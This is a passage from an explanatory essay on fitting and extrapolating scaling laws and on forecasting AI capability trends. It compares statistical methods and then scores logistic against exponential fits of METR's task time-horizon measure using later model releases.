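This uncertainty can reverse a practical decision. The same study compared transformers that place normalisation layers before each block's main computation (pre-norm) with transformers that place them after it (post-norm). With a separate floor for each design, the fitted curves implied that post-norm would eventually be better, at sizes beyond those tested, but with a shared floor pre-norm stayed ahead. Fitted to models with 4 and 34 million parameters, the two versions predicted the losses at 134 million about equally well, so a held-out test at about four times the size of the largest fitted model could not show which version was better.

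### The spread of tokens per parameter

With two inputs, the runs may also fail to separate the effect of model size from the effect of data. Many developers train every model with the same number of tokens per parameter, k. The Chinchilla form then becomes

L = E + A/N^α + B · k^(−β)/N^β

If α and β are close, the last two terms shrink at almost the same rate, and the runs determine little more than their sum. The refitted Chinchilla law has nearly equal exponents, and each term contributes about 0.36 nats for a model with one billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. A fit that instead assigned 0.54 nats to model size and 0.18 to data would predict almost the same loss for other models at that ratio. But for a one-billion-parameter model at 100 tokens per parameter, the first fit predicts a loss of 2.37 nats and the second 2.45.

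Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, used the condition number to analyse this problem. It measures how much small errors in the data can change the estimates of A and B. When the data cover only one tokens-per-parameter ratio, the condition number grows as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents, so halving the gap makes it about four times as large.

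They also trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters on five text collections, using two designs to choose the model sizes and amounts of data. One design used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other was a grid that crossed ten model sizes with 12 amounts of data, which gave a wider spread of ratios. They fitted four formulas to each design and scored them on the same held-out runs. Formulas fitted to the grid gave better predictions than those fitted to the other design in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons.

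These comparisons cover 50 combinations of formula, text collection and training stage, each repeated with 30 random seeds for the optimiser, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of separate combinations would. The grid gave a lower average error in 49 of the 50 combinations. The held-out runs were also close to the fitted ones, with at most about twice as much data as any run in the grid.

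The narrower design had the better in-sample fit, with an average R² (the share of variation in loss that the formula explains) of 0.985, against 0.953 for the wider design. It did worse on the held-out runs, averaging 0.837 against 0.932. Runs that all lie near one line are easy to fit because they test little of the formula. In-sample fit is therefore a poor way to choose which runs to train, even when it ranks formulas correctly on a given set of runs.

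The advantage of a wide spread did not carry over clearly to other researchers' runs. When Kricheli and colleagues drew equal-sized subsets from ten public releases, the more spread-out subsets won about half of the comparisons. On the five releases made up of fully trained runs, they won 47%.

For new experiments, Kricheli and colleagues recommend choosing two widely separated ratios of tokens to parameters, dividing the runs equally between them, and calculating the condition number before training. Ratios of 20 and 400 tokens per parameter pass their quick test. A developer who will always train at one ratio needs this less, because the sum of the two terms is enough to predict the loss at that ratio.

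### Intervals from past forecast errors

A range of near-equal fits leaves out the error of the formula itself. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu include part of that error by measuring how badly the formula has forecast in the past. They adapt conformal prediction, a general method for turning past errors into prediction intervals:

1. Sort the runs by the quantity to extrapolate, such as compute.
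2. Fit the formula to the lowest 40% and predict all the runs above them.
3. Record each error as log(predicted loss) − log(measured loss).
4. Move the cut up by 5 percentage points, refit and repeat, up to a cut at 85%.
5. Pool the errors and find the range that leaves out 5% at each end.

The final step applies this range to a new prediction. If the range is −0.01 to 0.03 and the new prediction is 2.00 nats, the 90% interval is 2.00 · e^(−0.03) to 2.00 · e^(0.01), or 1.94 to 2.02 nats. The interval extends further below the prediction than above it because the formula's past predictions were more often too high.

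An interval from refitting to resampled data would measure only the uncertainty in the fitted curve, so it would shrink as runs accumulate even if the formula were wrong. The conformal interval also reflects any consistent bias in past forecasts.

The interval's 90% guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the new error behaves like another draw from the recorded errors. Extrapolation makes this assumption less plausible. Bryant and Liu pool the errors from all distances, so the interval has the same relative width at a forecast distance of 2 as at 100. If the runs are spread evenly on a log scale over a factor of 1,000, half of the recorded errors come from distances below about 4. The plotted intervals for the seven large Farseer runs extend only to 5.4 times the fitted compute, and Bryant and Liu do not report how often their intervals contain the measured loss.

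The constructed example with forms A and B shows how the assumption can fail. A's largest back-test error in log₁₀ loss was 0.102, but its errors at two and three decades beyond the full data were 0.177 and 0.288. Even an interval as wide as A's largest back-test error would have missed the true loss at both distances. For B, such an interval would have contained the true loss at two decades and narrowly missed it at three. The intervals are least reliable for a form whose errors grow quickly with distance, and this growth may not be visible within the range of the data.

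### Averaging, reporting a range or training a larger model

A researcher who can't tell which form will predict best could average several. In the constructed example, A predicts a loss of 0.565 at three decades and B predicts 1.579. Their average, 1.07, is close to the true loss of 1.095, and it is also more accurate than either form at one and two decades. In one real example, from the opening case, the pure power law and the formula with a floor of 1.8 missed the autoregressive model's loss at a distance of 3 by equal amounts in opposite directions, so their average would have been almost exact.

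Averaging works this well only if the errors have opposite signs and the weights let them cancel. One common method weights each form in proportion to e^(−AIC/2). In the constructed example, this would give A about 93% of the weight and lower the average at three decades to 0.63, little better than A alone. Weights based on the back-tests would also favour A. With equal weights, the squared error of the average cannot exceed the average of the forms' squared errors, which protects against relying entirely on the worst form. But averaging can't remove an error that every candidate shares. In the artificial case of Mlodozeniec and Frei, all the near-optimal fits predict too high a loss, so their average does too.

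Reporting a range shows the disagreement. In the opening case, the formulas with no floor and with floors from 1.2 to 1.8 nats give predictions from 1.79 to 2.03 nats at 10²² FLOPs. A developer can then check whether a decision would be the same throughout the range. Deciding which fits to include is difficult. A 1% tolerance is strict for noisy data. With ten points, least squares and normal errors, a 1% higher sum of squares raises −2ℓ by only 0.1. The usual 95% range for a single quantity allows a rise of 3.84, or a sum of squares about 47% higher. A range based on the noise could therefore be much wider than one based on a 1% tolerance, but it would still include only the formulas someone had tried.

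One larger run can reduce both problems. Suppose the researcher in the opening case adds a measurement at 10²¹ FLOPs, ten times the largest original budget. For the power law plus floor, the same linear approximation then gives a standard error at 10²² FLOPs nearly five times smaller. Reaching the same precision by repeating the five original measurements would take about 22 of each, and about four times as much compute as the single larger run.

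The larger measurement would also help to choose the form. At 10²¹ FLOPs, the pure power law predicts 2.06 nats, while the versions with floors of 1.2 and 1.8 predict about 2.11 and 2.17. These gaps are large compared with the typical error of 0.003 nats in the original fit. But a measurement at ten times the largest budget would take about five times as much compute as the original five combined, and the target budget would still be ten times larger.

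A larger run can also reveal a change that no analysis of the small runs would find. For example, running both of Xiao's training recipes at ten times the largest fitted compute would have shown that the baseline was already ahead, far earlier than the fits predicted.

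## Trends over time, scored after the fact

A developer who doubts a scaling law can test it by paying for a larger training run. Someone who forecasts a trend over time has to wait for new data or back-test the formula on past data. Older technologies suit back-tests because their records cover decades, which allows forecasts over many time horizons.

### Costs of older technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used rolling-origin back-tests to compare how well six formulas predicted the costs of 62 technologies. One formula was a general version of Moore's law, under which cost falls exponentially with time. Another was Wright's law, proposed in 1936, under which cost is a power law in cumulative production, the total number of units made so far.

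Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but those from Moore's law were almost as good because production also tended to grow exponentially. If cost falls as e^(−mt) and cumulative production grows as e^(gt), then cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −m/g, so both laws hold.

Wright's law and Moore's law make different predictions only when the growth rate of production changes. Suppose cost has fallen by 10% a year while cumulative production grew by 20% a year, which gives Wright's law an exponent of −0.58. If cumulative production then grows by only 5% a year, Wright's law predicts a 2.8% annual fall in cost, while Moore's law still predicts 10%. After ten years the predictions differ by a factor of 2.2. A back-test on decades of steady growth can't show which law is right, however many technologies it includes.

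Long records do show how the errors of an exponential trend grow. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift and tested this on 53 technologies. In the simplest version, where the yearly shocks are independent with variance σ², a trend estimated from m years has this error variance τ years ahead:

σ² · (τ + τ²/m)

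The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated drift. With six years of data, the typical error is about three times as large six years ahead as one year ahead, even though the exponential form is correct.

Many technologies spread quickly, then level off. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, studied how to choose among 29 growth curves for such cases. They grouped the curves by when they reach their inflection, the point where absolute growth starts to slow. In simulations, measures of fit and stability were better at identifying the right group than the single best curve. Combined forecasts also tended to beat individual ones. The timing of the inflection is now the main dispute about the best-known trend in AI.

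### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced that trend in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary of a paper by Thomas Kwa and colleagues. Scores on an ordinary test stop at 100%, so they must level off eventually. Kwa and colleagues wanted a measure without a ceiling, and used the time that people need for the tasks an AI system can do. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the calculation has four steps:

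1. Pay skilled people to attempt each task, and take the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, t.
2. Run the AI system about six times on every task and record its successes.
3. Fit the probability of success as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h and β are constants for that system. A task of length h has a success probability of 50%, so h is the system's time horizon.
4. Fit a straight line to log h against the release dates of the leading systems.

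The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025. The model reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to 27 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.58 and a success rate of about 43% on eight-hour tasks.

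Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The straight line explained 98% of the variation in log h. A linear trend in h fitted much worse, as did a hyperbolic one, which grows faster than an exponential and becomes infinite on a finite date.

METR does not use a logistic curve, which grows exponentially at first and then levels off, because it had seen no sign of a slowdown. The algebra shows why a slowdown is hard to see. If E is the exponential that matches the early growth and K is the ceiling, the logistic curve is

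h = E/(1 + E/K)

The curve falls short of the exponential by the fraction h/K. The shortfall is 5% when the time horizon is at 5% of its ceiling, and reaches half only when the time horizon is at half its ceiling. Measurements of time horizons are often uncertain by more than a factor of two, so a single measurement may not show any sign of a ceiling until the time horizon is halfway to it. Small changes in the early data can therefore greatly change the fitted ceiling, much as they change the fitted floor of a power law.

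### A curve that levels off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They estimated the inflection point at 6 June 2025, which had already passed. The mean squared error was 27.4 for their curve and 339.9 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical errors of 5.2 and 18.4 minutes.

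Under the formula for normal errors given earlier, the logistic curve has the lower AIC by about 36, even after the penalty for its extra constant. That would be strong in-sample evidence if both curves had been fitted in the same way, but they were not. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the time horizons, so a 20% miss counts equally for every model. Ge and his co-authors fitted their curve by minimising squared error in minutes, and then scored both curves in minutes. An exponential fitted their way would score at least as well as METR's line, and probably better.

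Squared error in minutes also gives little weight to most of the history. GPT-4, from March 2023, has a time horizon of about four minutes. Predicting zero for it would add only about 16 to the total squared error, which is about 411 for the logistic curve. On a logarithmic scale, the error would be infinite. Missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by 20% would add about 750. The score therefore mostly measures how closely each curve fits a few models from 2025.

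In-sample criteria can't rank the curves without an assumption about errors. If the errors are the same size in minutes at every scale, squared error in minutes is the right measure. The published uncertainties suggest that the errors are roughly proportional to the time horizon, which would make squared error in log minutes the better choice. Ranking the curves by likelihood can give either answer, depending on the error distribution the researcher assumes.

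Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they evaluated their curves only in-sample. They argue that data alone can't rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau, and they consider both plausible. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, another reanalysis, reaches a similar conclusion about the shape of the trend.

Even then, the doubling time gave some evidence against a plateau. On a logistic curve, the growth rate of log h is proportional to 1 − h/K, so by the inflection it has fallen to half its initial value and the doubling time has doubled. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) estimated doubling times of about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Growth on the logarithmic scale was therefore speeding up when the logistic curve required it to slow,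 though estimates from a few months of releases are noisy.

### Scoring the curves on later models

A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection, so doubling its value there gives the ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR measured 92 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 110 for Grok 4, released in July. Interpolating between the two gives about 103 minutes at the inflection on 6 June, and therefore a ceiling of about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours. The curve need not pass exactly through that point, so the ceiling could be from about 3 to 4 hours.

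The table compares this ceiling with two exponential curves and one accelerating curve, which all start from GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes in August 2025. One exponential doubles every seven months, METR's original estimate, and the other every 135 days, Greenblatt's estimate for 2025. The accelerating curve also starts with a doubling time of 135 days, but each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The 10% is illustrative, not fitted. Time horizons are in hours, and the number in brackets is the size of the error in log₁₀ units, where 0.30 means a factor of two.

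| Model | Months after GPT-5 | Measured | Levelling off, at its ceiling | Exponential, 7 months | Exponential, 135 days | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 3.4 (0.15) | 3.3 (0.17) | 4.0 (0.08) | 4.0 (0.08) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.0 | 12 | 3.4 (0.55) | 4.1 (0.46) | 5.8 (0.32) | 5.9 (0.31) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15.5 | about 40 | 3.4 (1.07) | 10.5 (0.58) | 25.5 (0.20) | 38.1 (0.02) |

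Using the ceiling gives the levelling-off curve its smallest possible error, because every later measurement is above the ceiling. Ge and colleagues had data up to November 2025, so their forecast distances are more than three months shorter than those in the table.

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 days after the last model in the fit, and its measured time horizon was already above the estimated ceiling. METR published that measurement in December, before the preprint, dated February 2026. But the measurement's 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, so it did not rule out the ceiling.

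Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gave a clearer result. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The whole interval is above both the ceiling and the prediction of the seven-month exponential, but it includes the predictions of the two faster curves, which differ by only 2%.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's trend in November, using a new suite that adds tasks that would take people much longer than those in the old one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (40 hours). That is about twelve times the ceiling of the levelling-off curve and four times the prediction of the seven-month exponential. The table dates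 the model to 20 November, the day of the update. If OpenAI had released it on 1 September, the three growing curves would predict 8, 17 and 22 hours, and their order would be the same.

Whether the levelling-off curve or the seven-month exponential is more accurate depends on how far ahead they forecast. After 3.6 months they are almost equally accurate, with the levelling-off curve very slightly ahead. After 15.5 months the exponential is ahead, and the two differ by a factor of three. The 15.5-month forecast is much better evidence against the plateau than the 3.6-month forecast.

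A measurement of "about a working week" is not good evidence for an accelerating trend over an exponential with a 135-day doubling time. The two predictions for November 2026 differ by a factor of 1.5, and the measurement is too rough to distinguish them. Faisal also notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

### Which years to fit

The choice of doubling time mattered about as much as the choice of functional form. After six months, switching from the seven-month exponential to the 135-day one reduced the error by 0.15, and switching from the levelling-off curve to the seven-month exponential reduced it by 0.09.

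The estimated doubling time depends partly on the start date a forecaster chooses for the data. *AGI Progress Journal*, a newsletter, lists METR's February 2026 estimates as 183 days when the fit covers all years and 123 days when it starts in 2023. Extrapolating from GPT-5 to November 2026 gives a time horizon of 14 hours with the first estimate and 33 hours with the second. Both fits are exponentials, and together they amount to a line with a bend on a log scale, like the broken power laws used for scaling curves.

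A small back-test in August 2025 would have given a forecaster some evidence of the bend and a reason to prefer a steeper line. Starting from GPT-4's four-minute time horizon in March 2023, a seven-month doubling time predicts about 69 minutes for GPT-5, half of what METR measured.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked directly for a change of pace and found an acceleration on three metrics. These metrics concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Another metric showed no acceleration, but Epoch AI had only about a year of data on it from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so there was little statistical power to detect a break.

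Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold a year before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once developers were spending a large share of their compute on reinforcement learning, the reward-based training just described. Tenfold growth a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate Faisal reports from METR's November update. The predicted slowdown had not appeared in the trend by November, but a fitted doubling time averages over earlier models and so responds late to a change.

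### The two-part model

Ge and colleagues also propose a more elaborate model, which is easy to confuse with their simple curve. It treats a model's time horizon as a product of two kinds of progress:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here d is the release date, b is the capability of the base model and r is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models without it. Both b and r follow logistic curves, and γ₁ and γ₂ are fitted constants. The estimated inflection points are 21 November 2024 for b and 6 June 2026 for r.

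An apparently exponential trend can come from several technologies that level off one after another. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for a product of k logistic curves with evenly spaced inflections. Before any of the curves levels off, the product grows like e^(kx), where x is time. Each time a curve levels off, the product's growth rate falls by one unit. After the last inflection the product is nearly constant, and only a new technology can keep the growth going.

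The two-part model has a mean squared error of 203.7, compared with 27.4 for the simple curve, but Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part model to success rates on individual tasks, not to the time horizons. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, so measurements up to the spring of 2026 can't distinguish the two.

Even the November update is hardly enough to tell the two forecasts apart. An exponential with a seven-month doubling time grows by a factor of 1.6 between early July and 20 November, so that is the largest gap that could have opened if the two-part forecast had stopped rising in July. This gap is much smaller than the fourfold error in the exponential's prediction for GPT-6 Astra. Both forecasts were too low, and the two-part forecast was lower because of its plateau.

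A supporter of the model could add a third technology to explain the extra growth. This would be consistent with the theory but would show that the theory is weak at forecasting, since the data up to 2025 contain no information about when a third technology will arrive or how much it will add.

There is also a causal argument for growth faster than an exponential, which is that AI systems increasingly help to develop their successors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic by METR. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research. If that contribution keeps growing, each doubling should take less time than the last. A one-time increase in speed would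 instead give a new exponential with a shorter doubling time. The measurements so far fit either possibility.

### Forecasts that people revised

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published a forecast in January 2026 and revised it in March. The longest measured time horizon in January was about five hours, for Opus 4.5. At the long-run rate of slightly less than two doublings a year, the horizon would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra allowed for a faster recent trend and gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40.

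In March, after METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6, Cotra judged the January forecast much too low and guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. The roughly 40 hours reported in November is at the top of the January range, 1.7 times the January median, and less than half of the March guess. A doubling time of 3.6 months would add only about 30% in the six weeks left in the year, which is not enough to reach 100 hours.

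Opus 4.6 may have been an unusually high point. A line from GPT-5 with a doubling time of 3.6 months passes through about seven hours at Opus 4.6's release date, which is within METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting a new forecast from the latest measurement carries all of that measurement's error forward. A line fitted to many models reduces the effect of the error but responds slowly when the trend really changes. The January forecast used the slower line with an adjustment, and was the more accurate of the two forecasts in November.

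Forecasts of faster-than-exponential growth have also missed, but by being too high. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, included such a curve for the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. A commenter on tdo's post read the curve as reaching four hours by the end of 2025. Opus 4.5, which then had the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured, managed 27 minutes, about a ninth of that. An exponential starting from GPT-5's 25 minutes and doubling every seven months would have predicted about 40 minutes.

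The slower exponential did better at an 80% success rate, but the faster curves did better at 50% over the same months. Opus 4.5 had more than twice GPT-5's time horizon at 50% but almost the same time horizon at 80%. If a forecaster had scored the curves on only one success rate, their conclusion about the pace of progress would have depended on which one they used.

### How the measure affects the shape

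Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, so a gain of one unit does not always represent the same improvement. Without equal units, the shape of a trend depends partly on the measure. In METR's formula, for example, if the log of the time horizon rises in a straight line with time, the success rate on tasks of any fixed length follows a logistic curve. The horizon then grows exponentially while the success rate levels off. With β at 0.58, raising the horizon from 1 hour to 4, 16, 64 and 256 hours raises the success rate on eight-hour tasks from 23% to 40%, 60%, 77% and 88%.

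A different definition can also make growth look faster. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% success rate with the success rate of people on tasks of the same length. The time horizon is then the task length at which the AI system's fitted success curve crosses the one for people. It doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period. When two curves are nearly parallel, a slight shift in one can move their crossing point a long way, so the measure can rise steeply, or become infinite, without a comparable jump in success rates.

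Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty based on which systems solved it, then related difficulty to human time with a flexible curve. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time.

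An AI system therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If underlying ability improved at a steady rate, the time horizon would rise quickly through the flat region and more slowly after it. This could exaggerate growth in 2023 and 2024, when the leading models passed through that range. It does not explain the faster growth in 2025 and 2026, when time horizons were already above 30 minutes.

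Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. In cross-validation, their curve predicts success better than METR's method. This result supports their account of the existing range of tasks, but it can't show how difficulty rises for tasks that take several weeks. Even in the existing suite, 29% of the human times are experts' estimates rather than measurements.

Task length becomes a more serious problem as time horizons grow. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its suite at the time. According to Cotra, only 19 of the software tasks had an estimated length of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra also points out that people can usually divide a months-long project into smaller tasks. If AI agents could divide work equally well, an agent that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might handle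 projects of almost any length, and its time horizon could rise sharply without a matching increase in ability. Cotra expects dividing work this way to succeed only partly.

METR also changed its task suite during the period used to score the forecasts. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of the 33 models with a larger set of tasks, and most new estimates were within the old intervals. The November update changed the tasks again. The levelling-off curve's ceiling comes from the oldest suite, while the 40-hour figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from the newest.

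These changes would have to be very large to reconcile that curve with the data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks nobody completed. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change time horizons by a factor of 2.3, well below the twelvefold gap between the ceiling and GPT-6 Astra. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying all time horizons by the same factor shifts the line up or down on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope.

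An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look too short relative to easy ones. ErnestScribbler could not test whether this happened. Such an error could affect the choice between an exponential and a slightly accelerating curve, since their predictions differ by much less than a factor of 2.3.

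### Tasks outside the test suite

A formula that accurately predicts METR's measure can still be wrong about the work people want AI to do. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of the evaluations useful. Faisal adds that the best model, Opus 5.5, was borderline on this task, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below the standard. That is progress, but a few grades on one task are not enough to tell whether it is exponential.

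Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with data from inside AI companies. According to Faisal's summary, the time horizon on real work at an 80% success rate was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates on METR's scale for the same models were roughly 6 and 9 hours, or 41 and 33 times as long. Naam derived these estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, rather than from METR's measurements, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.

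If the ratio between the two measures stayed constant, their trends would differ only in level, and the same functional form would predict both. Naam argues that the ratio is growing, because OpenAI's internal time horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did. That would mean a longer doubling time for real work, and possibly a trend with a different shape. Four months of data from one company is too little to determine either, especially since employees may give AI systems harder tasks as the systems improve.
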